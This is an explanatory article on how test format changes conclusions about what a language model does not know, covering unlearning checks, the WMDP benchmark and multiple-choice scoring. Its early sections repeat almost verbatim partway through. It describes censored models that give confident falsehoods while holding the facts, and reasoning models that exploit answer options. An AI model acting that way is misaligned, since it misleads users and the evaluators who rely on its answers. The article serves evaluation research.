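# How the format of a test changes conclusions about what a language model does not know

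## What does it mean to say that a language model lacks some knowledge?

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict how a piece of text continues. Most tests of these models are meant to show what they know, but some are meant to show what they don't know. A developer may remove every document on a dangerous subject before training (data filtering), or train a finished model further so that it loses what it learned about the subject (unlearning). Someone then has to check that the knowledge is missing. Other developers remove nothing and want to show that their model knows too little to help anyone build a weapon. All of these cases involve an absence claim, which is a claim that a model lacks a given piece or body of knowledge.

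The evidence that a language model lacks some knowledge is usually that it gives wrong answers. But the number of wrong answers depends on the elicitation format, which is how the tester poses the question and determines the model's answer. A model can fail a question in a chat window and still pick the right answer from a list, or complete a sentence with it. So before concluding from wrong answers that a model lacks the knowledge, the tester has to consider what else could have caused them.

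### How a model turns text into an answer

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Loyola Marymount University's *Introduction to Large Language Models* writes this as P(wₙ | w₁, w₂, …, wₙ₋₁), the probability of the next token given all the tokens before it. To generate text, a program picks one token from this distribution, appends it and runs the model again. It can take the most probable token each time (greedy decoding) or draw at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling). With sampling, the same model can give different answers to the same question. Between input and output, the model computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. The model stores what it has learned in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusted and that stay fixed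 afterwards. A model has encoded a fact if its parameters store it, whether or not the model can produce the fact when asked.

A language model processes a question like any other text, and it answers the question when the answer is a probable continuation. Teaching slides from Stanford University illustrate this by giving a model the string "Who wrote The Origin of Species" and looking at which word comes next. A base model, trained only to continue text, may continue with Darwin's name, but it may also continue with another quiz question, since quiz questions often come in lists.

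Developers make a chat model by training a base model further on conversations. This training makes helpful replies more likely, and also refusals on some subjects. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that the conversation is still a single sequence of tokens, with special markers (the chat template) that separate the user's text from the model's reply. Testers can choose whether to use the template. According to lm-evaluation-harness' *chat templates*, part of the manual for a common testing program, testers set the chat template separately from the layout of the question, and can also write the opening words of the reply, such as "The answer is:". Testers can therefore give the same model the same question in many forms.

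### One fact in five formats

The rock band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact as an example in its study of why models get facts wrong. Someone could test a model on it in these five ways.

| Format | What the model receives | How the tester reads the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
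| Chat question | "Where did Oasis play their first gig?", inside a chat template | Checks whether the written reply names the Boardwalk |
| Raw completion | "Oasis played their first gig at the", with no template | Checks whether the continuation names the Boardwalk |
| Multiple choice | The question and four Manchester venues, lettered A to D | Takes the letter the model writes, or the letter it finds most probable (letter scoring) |
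| Text scoring | The question, followed by one venue's name at a time | Compares the length-adjusted probabilities of the four names |
| Probe | A true or false statement about the venue | Feeds the hidden states to a small classifier trained to tell true from false |

The chat question requires the most beyond knowing the fact. The model has to treat the text as a request, answer at the right level of detail ("in Manchester" is true but gets no credit), and rank the Boardwalk above everything else it might write. On a sensitive subject, it also has to answer rather than refuse. Raw completion helps by removing the instruction and looking more like the text the model learned from. But the sentence has other good continuations, such as "at the end of the summer". Calderon and colleagues encountered this ambiguity with chat models and added a task that keeps the surrounding passage and ends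 it with an explicit question.

Multiple choice requires the model to connect a letter with the text beside it instead of producing the name. A model that cannot do this will score near the chance level of 25% even on facts it has encoded. The options can also help the model, which may rule out three venues or pick up a shortcut, a cue in the options that reveals the answer. Text scoring does not require the model to use letters or follow instructions, but a common phrase can score highest simply because it is common. With a probe, the model does not have to answer at all, but the tester needs labelled statements, access to the hidden states, and some reason to think that the classifier reads information out of the model instead of learning the fact from its own training examples.

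Several of these formats measure the same probability distribution in different ways. Suppose that after "Oasis played their first gig at the" a model gives 20% to "end", 4% to "Boardwalk" and 1% to each of three rival venues (the numbers are invented). Greedy decoding never produces "Boardwalk". Sampling produces it about once in 25 tries. Comparing the probabilities of the four venues ranks it first every time. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, point out that the underlying probabilities are the same whether the tester lets the model write freely or compares fixed options, but free production can miss a distinction that the comparison detects. Across tests of reasoning, word prediction and grammar, they found lower scores when the task made more demands unrelated to the ability being tested, and the drop was largest in models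 with fewer parameters and less training. Claims that a small model lacks a fact are therefore harder to support, because the model may fail a demanding format for reasons that have little to do with that fact.

However, the ranking of formats is not fixed. Hu and Frank cite work in which models did better at producing answers than at choosing them, possibly because the wrong options were deliberately hard. Asking a base model a question in chat form can be close to meaningless. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, notes that in a test of whether a model can track another person's false belief, a base model may be unable to reply in the required form but still show the ability in the probabilities it gives to alternative endings.

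### Three states behind a wrong answer

If the model names the wrong club, it may never have encoded the fact, either because the fact was missing or rare in the training text or because the model was too small to store it. Calderon and colleagues call such unencoded facts "empty shelves" in their title.

A model may also have encoded a fact that the question does not bring out. Calderon and colleagues mention a model that can say where Oasis first played but not which band first played at the Boardwalk. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models definitions and asked for the word. For the belief that countries should run their foreign relations without consulting others, the open model Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts, but it picked the correct word, "unilateralism", from four options in every ordering tested. When the prompt added that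 the word begins with u, the model produced "unilateralism" in all 20 samples, compared with none of 20 in a new run without the letter and none with a wrong letter.

Xia and colleagues call this episode unusually clean, but they concede that they cannot tell from their controls whether the model retrieved the word or searched its stored words for one that fit both the definition and the letter. Either way, 21 failures had not shown that the word was missing. The same kind of cue recovered 63% of failures on English words but only 2% of failures on 300 facts that were not about words, so a tester cannot assume that some simple hint will expose whatever a model has stored.

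In the remaining case, the model retrieves the fact but withholds it. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) describes open models from Chinese developers that often refuse, deflect or state falsehoods when a user asks about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The same models sometimes answer correctly, which shows that they hold the information. A tester can recognize a refusal, but a confident falsehood looks the same as an error made from ignorance, and a tester who counts only correct answers will record it as one.

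Accuracy alone cannot show whether a model never encoded a fact or encoded it but cannot recall it. Calderon and colleagues try to separate these states by testing the model's behaviour. They count a fact as encoded if the model gets it right in more than half of its gradable responses on at least one of two tasks that recreate the original context. One task uses a Wikipedia passage cut off just before the answer, and the other uses the same passage ending in a question. They count the fact as known only if the model passes all four plain questions, which cover both directions of the fact in two wordings each. Encoding requires success on only one task because a single reproduction is enough to show storage, while robust knowledge should survive rewording. By this measure, recall failures remain common even in very capable models. However, Calderon and colleagues still classify a fact as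 not encoded when the model fails both tasks, and they acknowledge that both tasks may miss a fact the model has encoded.

Asking the model which state it is in gives mixed results. Xia and colleagues let models report that a word was on the tip of their tongue, and the reports were about as frequent for words the models could not recognise as for words they could (an odds ratio of 1.06, where 1 means no relation). But simply prompting a censored model to classify its own responses as true or false came close to the best result an uncensored model achieved. Judging whether a statement is false is a different task from diagnosing why a word failed to appear.

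### Availability and accessibility

Psychologists have studied this problem in people. In *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) read lists of 12, 24 or 48 words to high-school students in the Toronto area and analysed recall from 929 students. Each list gave the name of a category before the word or words that belonged to it, as in "weapons: bomb, cannon". Half the students then wrote down the words they remembered on blank lines, while the other half did so in booklets that listed the category names.

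The category names improved recall on every list, and the improvement was clear on all but one. On the longest list, with one word per category, they raised recall by about 20 words, or 126%. Both groups had heard the same list under the same conditions, so the same information must have been in memory when the test began. Tulving and Pearlstone also checked whether students had just guessed likely members of each category. On the list with the smallest clear improvement, guessing could account for about 0.16 of a word, and the actual gain was ten times that. They concluded that what a person can access under one set of conditions does not reveal what is available in memory.

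Tulving and Pearlstone also deliberately chose cues over a recognition test. In recognition the tester supplies the whole item and the person only has to judge it, so they considered comparisons of recall with recognition only partly relevant to whether enough had been stored to reproduce the word. The same reservation applies to multiple choice, where picking the Boardwalk from a list is weaker evidence than producing it after a hint. Recognition tests also don't always detect what recall tests miss. Tulving's *When is recall higher than recognition?* reports that 16 people who had learned 48 word pairs to perfection failed to recognise about 10% of the learned words in a recognition test.

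In 1965, Noam Chomsky drew a related distinction in linguistics between competence (the underlying capacity) and performance (what a system does on a given occasion). Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, point out that a student who cheats can perform well without competence, while a knowledgeable student who panics can perform badly despite having it. They think researchers remember that a language model can perform well without competence but forget that a competent model can perform badly. They list things that can cause such failures, including irrelevant task demands, too little computation before the answer, and interference from another process in the network.

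Researchers can test whether a particular format kept a model from showing what it knows. They can change the format, or give the same test to a model known to have the knowledge (a positive control) and see whether it passes. Without such checks, any wrong answer might be the fault of the format, and no claim that a model lacks some knowledge could be confirmed or refuted. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, which leaves open much of what counts as ideal.

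### Why a score is a lower bound

If a model answers correctly and neither luck nor a shortcut can explain it, the model has the fact. If it fails, the tester has learned only that this format, with this wording and this number of attempts, did not produce the answer. The number of attempts matters because a model can miss an answer many times in a row that it would sometimes give. Xia and colleagues calculate that a word with a 10% chance of appearing in each sample has a 12% chance of not appearing in any of 20 samples.

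Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, called the result of any single prompt a lower bound on what a model knows. They tested BERT, an early Google model that fills in missing words, on the LAMA benchmark, a collection of facts posed as sentences with a blank. LAMA had one handwritten sentence per type of fact. They collected alternatives from Wikipedia and made others by translating sentences into German and back. Small changes in wording could change the model's answer. After "DirectX is developed by", the smaller BERT model's first guess could be Intel, but after "DirectX is created by" it was Microsoft, the right answer.

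## What does it mean to say that a language model lacks some knowledge?

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. People usually test these models to show what they know, but sometimes to show what they don't know. A developer may remove every document on a dangerous subject before training (data filtering), or train a finished model further so that it loses what it had learned (unlearning). Someone then has to check that the knowledge is missing. Other developers remove nothing and want to show that their model knows too little to help anyone build a weapon. All of them are making an absence claim, which is a claim that a model lacks a given piece or body of knowledge.

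The evidence that a language model lacks some knowledge is usually that it gave wrong answers. But the number of wrong answers depends on the elicitation format, which is how the tester asks for the knowledge and reads the answer. A model can answer a question wrongly in a chat window and still pick the right answer from a list, or complete a sentence with it. So the tester has to consider other causes of the wrong answers before concluding that the model lacks the knowledge.

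### How a model turns text into an answer

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in its vocabulary, the model then computes the probability that it comes next given all the tokens before it, which Loyola Marymount University's *Introduction to Large Language Models* writes as P(wₙ | w₁, w₂, …, wₙ₋₁). To generate text, a program picks one token from this distribution, appends it and runs the model again. It can take the most probable token each time (greedy decoding) or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling). With sampling, the same model can give different answers to the same question. Between input and output, the network computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. What the model has learned is stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusted and that stay fixed afterwards. A model has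 encoded a fact if its parameters store it, whether or not the model can produce the fact when asked.

A language model treats a question like any other text, and answers it when the answer is a probable continuation. Teaching slides from Stanford University describe question answering this way, as giving the model a string with the question "Who wrote The Origin of Species" and looking at which word comes next. A base model, trained only to continue text, may continue with Darwin's name or with another quiz question, since quiz questions often come in lists.

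Developers make a chat model by training a base model further on conversations, which makes helpful replies more probable and, on some subjects, refusals too. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that a conversation is still a single sequence of tokens, with special markers (the chat template) that separate the user's text from the model's reply. Testers can choose whether to use the template. According to *chat templates*, part of the manual for the common testing program lm-evaluation-harness, testers set the question's layout and the chat template separately, and can also write the opening words of the reply, such as "The answer is:". Testers can therefore give the same model the same question in many forms.

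### One fact in five formats

The rock band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), a study of why models get facts wrong, uses this fact as an example. A tester could test a model on it in these five ways.

| Format | What the model receives | How the tester reads the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
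| Chat question | "Where did Oasis play their first gig?", inside a chat template | Checks whether the written reply names the Boardwalk |
| Raw completion | "Oasis played their first gig at the", with no template | Checks whether the continuation names the Boardwalk |
| Multiple choice | The question and four Manchester venues, lettered A to D | Takes the letter the model writes, or the letter it finds most probable (letter scoring) |
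| Text scoring | The question, followed by one venue's name at a time | Compares the length-adjusted probabilities of the four names |
| Probe | A true or false statement about the venue | Feeds the hidden states to a small classifier trained to tell true from false |

Answering the chat question requires the most beyond knowing the fact. The model has to treat the text as a request, answer at the right level of detail ("in Manchester" is true but gets no credit), and rank the Boardwalk above everything else it might write. On a sensitive subject, it also has to answer rather than refuse. Raw completion helps by removing the instruction and looking more like the text the model learned from, but the sentence has other good continuations ("at the end of the summer"). Calderon and colleagues encountered this ambiguity with chat models and added a task that keeps the surrounding passage and ends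 with an explicit question.

In multiple choice, the model has to connect a letter with the text beside it instead of producing the name. A model that cannot do this will score near chance (25%) even on facts it has encoded. The list also helps, because the model may rule out three venues or pick up a shortcut, a cue in the options that gives the answer away. Text scoring needs neither letters nor instructions, but a common phrase can score highest simply because it is common. With a probe, the model does not have to answer, but the tester needs access to the hidden states, labelled statements, and some reason to think that the classifier reads information out of the model instead of learning the fact from its own training examples.

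Several of these formats read the same distribution differently. Suppose that after "Oasis played their first gig at the" a model gives 20% to "end", 4% to "Boardwalk" and 1% to each of three rival venues (the numbers are invented). Greedy decoding never produces the Boardwalk. Sampling produces it about once in 25 tries. Comparing the four venues ranks it first every time. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, make the general point that free production and a comparison of fixed options draw on the same probabilities, but free production can miss a distinction that the comparison picks up. Across tests of reasoning, word prediction and grammar, they found lower scores where the task made more demands unrelated to the ability being tested, and the loss was largest in models with fewer parameters and less training. This makes it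 harder to conclude that a small model lacks a fact, because it may fail a demanding format for reasons that have little to do with that fact.

No format is always easier, however. Hu and Frank cite work in which models did better at producing answers than at choosing them, possibly because the wrong options were deliberately hard. A chat question can also be close to meaningless for a base model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of testing whether a model can track another person's false belief. A base model may be unable to reply in the required form but still show the ability in the probabilities it gives to alternative endings.

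### Three states behind a wrong answer

If the model names the wrong club, it may never have encoded the fact, either because the fact was missing or rare in the training text or because the model was too small to store it. Calderon and colleagues call this "empty shelves" in their title.

A model may also have encoded a fact that the question does not bring out. Calderon and colleagues mention a model that can answer where Oasis first played but not which band first played at the Boardwalk. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models definitions and asked for the word. One definition, for "unilateralism", was the belief that countries should run their foreign relations without consulting others. The open model Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts, but it picked "unilateralism" from four options in every ordering tested. When the prompt added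 that the word begins with u, the model produced "unilateralism" in 20 of 20 samples, compared with none of 20 new samples without the letter and none with a wrong letter.

Xia and colleagues call this episode unusually clean, but they concede that their controls do not distinguish retrieval from a search through stored words that fit both the definition and the letter. Either way, the 21 failures did not show that the word was missing. On 300 facts that were not about words, the same kind of cue recovered only 2%, compared with 63% for English words, so a tester cannot assume that a simple hint will reveal whatever a model has stored.

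In the remaining case, the model retrieves the fact but withholds it. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) describes open models from Chinese developers that often refuse, deflect or state falsehoods when a user asks about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The same models sometimes answer correctly, which shows that they have the information. A tester can recognize a refusal, but a confident falsehood looks the same as ignorance, and a tester who only counts correct answers will record it as ignorance.

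Accuracy alone cannot show whether a model failed to encode a fact or encoded it but cannot recall it. Calderon and colleagues try to separate the two by the model's behaviour. They count a fact as encoded if the model gets it right in more than half of its gradable responses on at least one of two tasks. Both tasks recreate the original context, one with a Wikipedia passage cut off just before the answer and the other with the same passage ending in a question. The researchers count the fact as known only if the model passes all four plain questions, which cover both directions of the fact in two wordings each. They set a lower bar for encoding because passing one task is enough to show storage, while robust knowledge should survive rewording. By this measure, recall failures remain common even in very capable models. However, the measure labels a fact as not encoded when the model fails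 both tasks, and Calderon and colleagues allow that the model may have encoded a fact that both tasks missed.

Asking the model which state it is in gives mixed results. Xia and colleagues let models report that a word was on the tip of their tongue, and the reports were about as frequent for words the models could not recognise as for words they could (an odds ratio of 1.06, where 1 means no relation). But prompting the censored models to classify their own responses as true or false came close to the upper bound set by an uncensored model. Judging whether a statement is false is a different task from diagnosing why a word failed to appear.

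### Availability and accessibility

Psychologists have studied this problem in people. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, read lists of 12, 24 or 48 words to high-school students and analysed the recall of 929 of them. The students heard a category name before each word or small group of words, such as "weapons" before "bomb" and "cannon". Half the students then wrote down the words they remembered on blank lines, while the other half did so in booklets that listed the category names.

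The category names improved recall on every list, and the improvement was clear on all but one. On the longest list with one word per category, they raised recall by about 20 words, or 126%. Because both groups had heard the same list under the same conditions, the same information must have been in memory when the test began. Tulving and Pearlstone also checked whether students had just guessed likely members of each category. On the list with the smallest clear difference, guessing could account for about 0.16 of a word, and the gain was more than ten times that. They concluded that what is available in a person's memory can't be inferred from what the person can access under one set of conditions.

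Tulving and Pearlstone used cues instead of a recognition test because a recognition test shows the person the whole item and only asks them to judge it. They therefore considered comparisons of recall with recognition only partly relevant to whether memory held enough to reproduce the word. Multiple choice has the same limitation, so picking the Boardwalk from a list is weaker evidence than producing it after a hint. People can also fail to recognise words they were able to recall. In *When is recall higher than recognition?*, Tulving had 16 people learn 48 word pairs until they could recall them perfectly. They then failed to recognise about 10% of the learned words in a recognition test.

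The linguist Noam Chomsky drew a related distinction in 1965 between competence (the underlying capacity) and performance (what a system does on a given occasion). Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, point out that a student who cheats can perform well without competence, while a knowledgeable student who panics can perform badly despite having it. In their view, researchers consider the first possibility when they evaluate language models but neglect the second. They list factors that can worsen a model's performance without affecting its competence, including irrelevant task demands, too little computation before the answer, and interference from another process in the network.

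Researchers can test whether a particular format caused a model to fail. They can change the format, or give the same test to a model that certainly has the knowledge (a positive control) and see whether it passes. Without such checks, any wrong answer could be blamed on the format, and no evidence could support a claim that a model lacks some knowledge. Millière and Rathkopf's definition of competence, the capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, doesn't settle the matter because it leaves much open about which conditions are ideal.

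### Why a score is a lower bound

If a model answers correctly and neither luck nor a shortcut can explain it, the model has the fact. A failure shows only that the fact did not come out in this format, with this wording and this number of attempts. Even 20 attempts can be too few, since Xia and colleagues calculate that a word with a 10% chance of appearing in each sample has a 12% chance of not appearing in any of 20 samples.

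Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, called the result of any given prompt a lower bound on what a model knows. They tested BERT, an early Google model that fills in missing words, on the LAMA benchmark, which poses facts as sentences with a blank. LAMA had one handwritten sentence for each type of fact, so they collected alternatives from Wikipedia and made others by translating sentences into German and back. Small changes in wording could change BERT's answer. Its first guess after "DirectX is developed by" was Intel, but replacing "developed" with "created" made it Microsoft, which is correct.

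With the handwritten sentences, the smaller version of BERT got 31.1% of the facts right. Using the best single replacement for each type of fact raised this to 34.1%, and a weighted combination of many prompts raised it to 39.6%. The model's parameters were the same in every test, so the first figure understated its knowledge by more than eight points.

A score is a lower bound on knowledge only if the tester has accounted for guessing, as Jiang and colleagues' data show. Always giving the most common answer for each type of fact scores 22.0% on the same questions, so some correct answers may reflect no knowledge of the particular fact. When they gave every distinct answer equal weight, this strategy scored only 2.2%, and the improvement was smaller, with scores rising from 22.8% to 26.6%. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) makes the same point about tests of grammar, where a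 model can achieve high accuracy by using shallow rules of thumb.

### WMDP and the inference from a low score

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, is a standard public test of dangerous knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released it in *The WMDP Benchmark* with 3,668 questions, each with four options. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists 1,273 biology questions and 408 chemistry questions, which leaves 1,987 for cybersecurity. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

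The benchmark is called a "proxy" because a public test of real weapons knowledge would itself be a hazard. Li and colleagues instead chose questions on knowledge that comes before the dangerous part, is close to it or is one component of it, and they removed sensitive and export-controlled material. They intended the benchmark both as a measure of hazardous knowledge and as a target for unlearning methods, which should lower the score while leaving other abilities intact. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the chemistry part, comparing probabilities, and cautions that the result is little evidence of whether a model would help someone in conversation or could use the knowledge in a multi-step task.

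Li and colleagues argue that a high score does not make a model unsafe, because the model may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. A low score, they argue, means that the model likely lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use. This absence claim rests on two inferences. The first is that a model that fails the questions lacks the proxy knowledge they test, and the second is that a model without the proxy knowledge also lacks the hazardous knowledge behind it. The first inference fails if the model has encoded the facts but cannot match letters to options, or if it withholds its answers. Refusals are rare in this format but do occur, and *Code World Model Preparedness Report* records that the open model gpt-oss-120b refused 1.7% of the chemistry questions. The second inference fails if a model has picked up specific hazardous material without the surrounding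 textbook knowledge. This seems less likely, but a score on the proxy questions could not reveal it.

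## What does a multiple-choice score show about knowledge?

A score on WMDP or any other multiple-choice test can overstate what a model knows because the options help it, or understate what it knows because it fails to match letters to options. The size of these errors depends partly on how the tester turns the model's probabilities into a choice.

### Two scoring rules

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how models process multiple-choice questions, gives this formula for letter scoring, where q is the question:

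answer = the letter L among A, B, C and D with the highest P(L | q, options)

In text scoring, where the model does not see the list of options, simply adding up the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens would favour short answers, because every extra token lowers the total. Testers therefore usually take the average. For an option with the tokens t₁, …, tₙ:

score = (1/n) × [log P(t₁ | q) + log P(t₂ | q, t₁) + … + log P(tₙ | q, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)]

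The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, average each option's score over its tokens, while some other testers divide by the number of characters.

The two rules can give different results for the same model. Suppose a model produces these numbers for the question of where Oasis played their first gig. The numbers and the way the names split into tokens are invented.

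| Option | Probability of the letter | Probabilities of the name's tokens | Probability of the whole name | Average log-probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A. Haçienda | 0.40 | 0.03, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.0027 | −1.97 |
| B. Boardwalk | 0.30 | 0.04, 0.9 | 0.036 | −1.66 |
| C. Apollo | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| D. Ritz | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −4.61 |

Text scoring picks the correct answer, the Boardwalk, while letter scoring picks the Haçienda. Without the length adjustment, text scoring would pick the Apollo. But the adjustment introduces its own bias, because "walk" is almost certain to follow "Board" whether or not the question is about Oasis, and this raises the Boardwalk's average.

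The scoring method also affects results in practice. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, tested OpenAI's GPT-3 on OpenBookQA, a set of 500 science questions with four options each. Scoring each answer by the probability of its text gave 35.0% with no adjustment, 46.8% with an adjustment for length, and 57.4% when they divided each answer's probability by the probability the model gave it without the question.

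### Correcting for guessing

The usual correction for guessing assumes that the model knows a share p of the answers and picks at random among the k options for the rest. Its accuracy is then A = p + (1 − p)/k, and solving for p gives

p = (kA − 1)/(k − 1)

A score of 40% on four-option questions therefore corresponds to knowing 20% of the answers, and a score of 25% to knowing none. Conversely, a model that can answer 60% of the questions without options should score 70% with them if it guesses the rest.

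Few models behave as the correction for guessing assumes. On four-option questions, a model that can always rule out two options and guesses between the other two will score about 50%. Its corrected score will imply that it knows about a third of the answers, although it does not know any of them outright. A model that always answers A will score about 25%, and its corrected score will be about zero, whatever it knows.

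A more general equation allows for such cases. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, apply it to software that detects refusals, but it fits multiple choice as well:

A = s × p + g × (1 − p)

Here s is the chance that the model scores a point on a question when it knows the answer, and g is the chance that it scores a point when it doesn't. The usual correction sets s to 1 and g to 1/k, which is 0.25 with four options. A score of 40% then means that the model knows 20% of the answers. If cues in the options raise g to 0.4, a model that knows none of the answers can also be expected to score 40%. If g is still 0.25 but the model picks the right letter for only half of what it knows (s = 0.5), the same score means that it knows 60%. The tester cannot distinguish these cases from the score alone and needs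 separate evidence about s and g.

### Answers that come from the options

*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) compared the scores of 27 models on 15 benchmarks with and without answer options. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before working out an answer. The gap was larger for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Nearly all reasoning models scored above 90% with the options, whereas OpenAI's o3 scored 77% without them. Random guessing cannot explain gaps of this size, because it adds at most 25 points on four-option questions, and it adds that much only for a model that knows nothing.

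In only about 23% of the cases where a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them, the model had worked through the problem properly, reached a slightly wrong result and chosen the nearest option. Models can also eliminate options or work backwards by trying each one in the problem. Multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to free answers as long as the models did all their reasoning before they saw the options, which supports this explanation. In another test, Raman and colleagues replaced the right answer in some questions with a statement that no other option was correct. This removed the option that a model could recognise or work back from, and accuracy fell by 2 to 15 points.

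These figures probably overstate the problem for tests of factual knowledge. Several of the benchmarks consist of mathematics, economics or programming problems, where trying out the options is especially useful. A program also graded the free answers by matching them to a stored answer, so it may have rejected some correct ones. And in ordinary letter scoring, a model has to give a letter immediately, so it has less opportunity to work backwards from the options. Testers should also be careful about interpreting a model's wrong choices, which often give a misleading picture of its actual mistake, according to the summary of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML.

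Models can even do well without seeing the question. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four open models only the answer options from three benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the models did significantly better than always choosing the most common letter. The largest gain was 33 points, for Llama-2 on HellaSwag, a test of how everyday scenes continue. People wrote HellaSwag's right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so the models may have identified the right answers by their style.

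Balepur and colleagues then tested why the models could score well without the question. To check for memorisation, they gave the models each question with four identical copies of the right answer, so that only a model that remembered the correct letter from its training data could do well. They found no strong evidence that any did. They also had the models judge each option in isolation. Judging options this way did not fully explain the scores on two of the benchmarks, which suggests that the models compared the options with each other. Finally, they asked the models to guess the missing question and answer it. In 42% of the 43 cases they examined where Llama-2 picked the right answer and its guessed question was answerable, the guess had the same meaning as the original. A model that can reconstruct a question from its options may well know something about the subject, so a high score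 without the question does not prove that the model used a superficial cue.

Adding harder options has not stopped models from answering some questions without seeing them. The benchmark MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, compared with four in its predecessor MMLU, a collection of exam questions from 57 subjects. When Raman and colleagues showed models only the options from MMLU-Pro, most of those without special reasoning training still scored 5% to 10% after correction for guessing. Using the options-only score as the baseline instead of 25% gives a better estimate of g. This matters for WMDP because its biology questions also contain shortcuts.

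When the claim is that a model lacks some knowledge, a high g (the probability that a model without the knowledge answers correctly) mostly causes false alarms, because such a model will score above chance and appear to have some of the knowledge. A low s (the probability that a model with the knowledge answers correctly) is more dangerous because it can make a model that has the knowledge appear to lack it.

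### Failing to link letters to answers

When a multiple-choice test is scored by letter, a model has to choose an option and then find its letter. Robinson and colleagues describe a question with the options pizza, lollipop and French beans. GPT-3 gave "A" the highest probability when A stood for pizza, and it still did after they reversed the order and A stood for French beans.

On OpenBookQA, GPT-3 scored 41.4% with letter scoring, 16 points below its best result with text scoring. Codex, which OpenAI made by further training GPT-3 on code, scored 83.0% with letters and at most 65.6% with text. Training on code is unlikely to teach a model much elementary science, so most of the improvement in the letter score probably came from better handling of letters. Some of it may have had another cause, since the best text score also rose by eight points.

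Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, found separate signs of the two steps, choosing an option and matching it to its letter, in two open models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Probes trained on the models' hidden states could detect the preferred option right after the model had read the last one, but could detect the letter only later, shortly before the model answered. When the researchers reassigned the letters and left the options in place, the early signal still matched the option and the late signal matched the new letter. A wrong letter can therefore come from a failure in the second step, although these experiments do not measure how often that happens.

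Developers of small models have adapted their tests to the difficulty these models have with choosing option letters. *OLMES* (2024), a standard for evaluating language models, notes that choosing letters is not a natural task for a base model. *Counting and Min-Cost Encoding for Tokenization in Large Language Models* (2026) scores the text of the answers instead, because base models typically need worked examples in the prompt before they can answer with letters. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on a family of open models, follows the OLMES standard of scoring both letters and answer text and using the better result. This is also sensible when claiming that a model doesn't know something, because a low score is more convincing if it is the best of several.

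Text scoring sometimes gives lower scores than letter scoring. Lee and colleagues compared the two rules on 22 models and eight benchmarks, without worked examples. On MMLU, the models averaged 63.6% with letters and 40.1% with text. Many exam questions, such as one that asks which option best describes a renewable energy source, are hard to answer without the options. On HellaSwag, which asks models to continue a passage, the averages were 34.4% with letters and 70.8% with text, or about 13% and 61% after correction for guessing. A tester who used only letters would conclude that these models know very little about how everyday scenes unfold. Adding up to ten worked examples narrowed the gaps but often did not close them.

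The scoring rule can also reverse a conclusion about how a model has changed. Abbas and colleagues tested small models before and after compressing them by storing their parameters with fewer bits. On 2,000 questions that each offered a correct and a made-up answer, compression raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 9.8 points under text scoring but lowered it by 13.6 points under letter scoring. Averaging over both orders of the options reduced that loss to 7.3 points.

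The equation for A shows how this can happen. If s and g stay the same, the score changes by (s − g) times the change in p. In that case, as long as s is larger than g, a poor format can hide part of a real change but cannot create or reverse one. But if the intervention also changes how the model handles answer letters, s and g change too, and the score can move in either direction with no change in knowledge. The same can happen when a tester compares a model before and after unlearning.

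### How wording affects text scoring

Under text scoring, a model may know an answer but still give a low probability to the test author's wording.

*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026) measures this effect by comparing models meant to have the same knowledge but different habits of wording. The researchers trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on a large body of English text, and matching models on a Spanish translation of it. They also trained a 1-billion-parameter model on English text that they had translated into Spanish and back. They tested the English and Spanish models on versions of the same benchmarks in each language. With ordinary text scoring, the English models scored 2.7 to 3.8 points higher than the Spanish models on MMLU. On HellaSwag, the model trained on the original English beat the one trained on back-translated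 English by 4.4 points.

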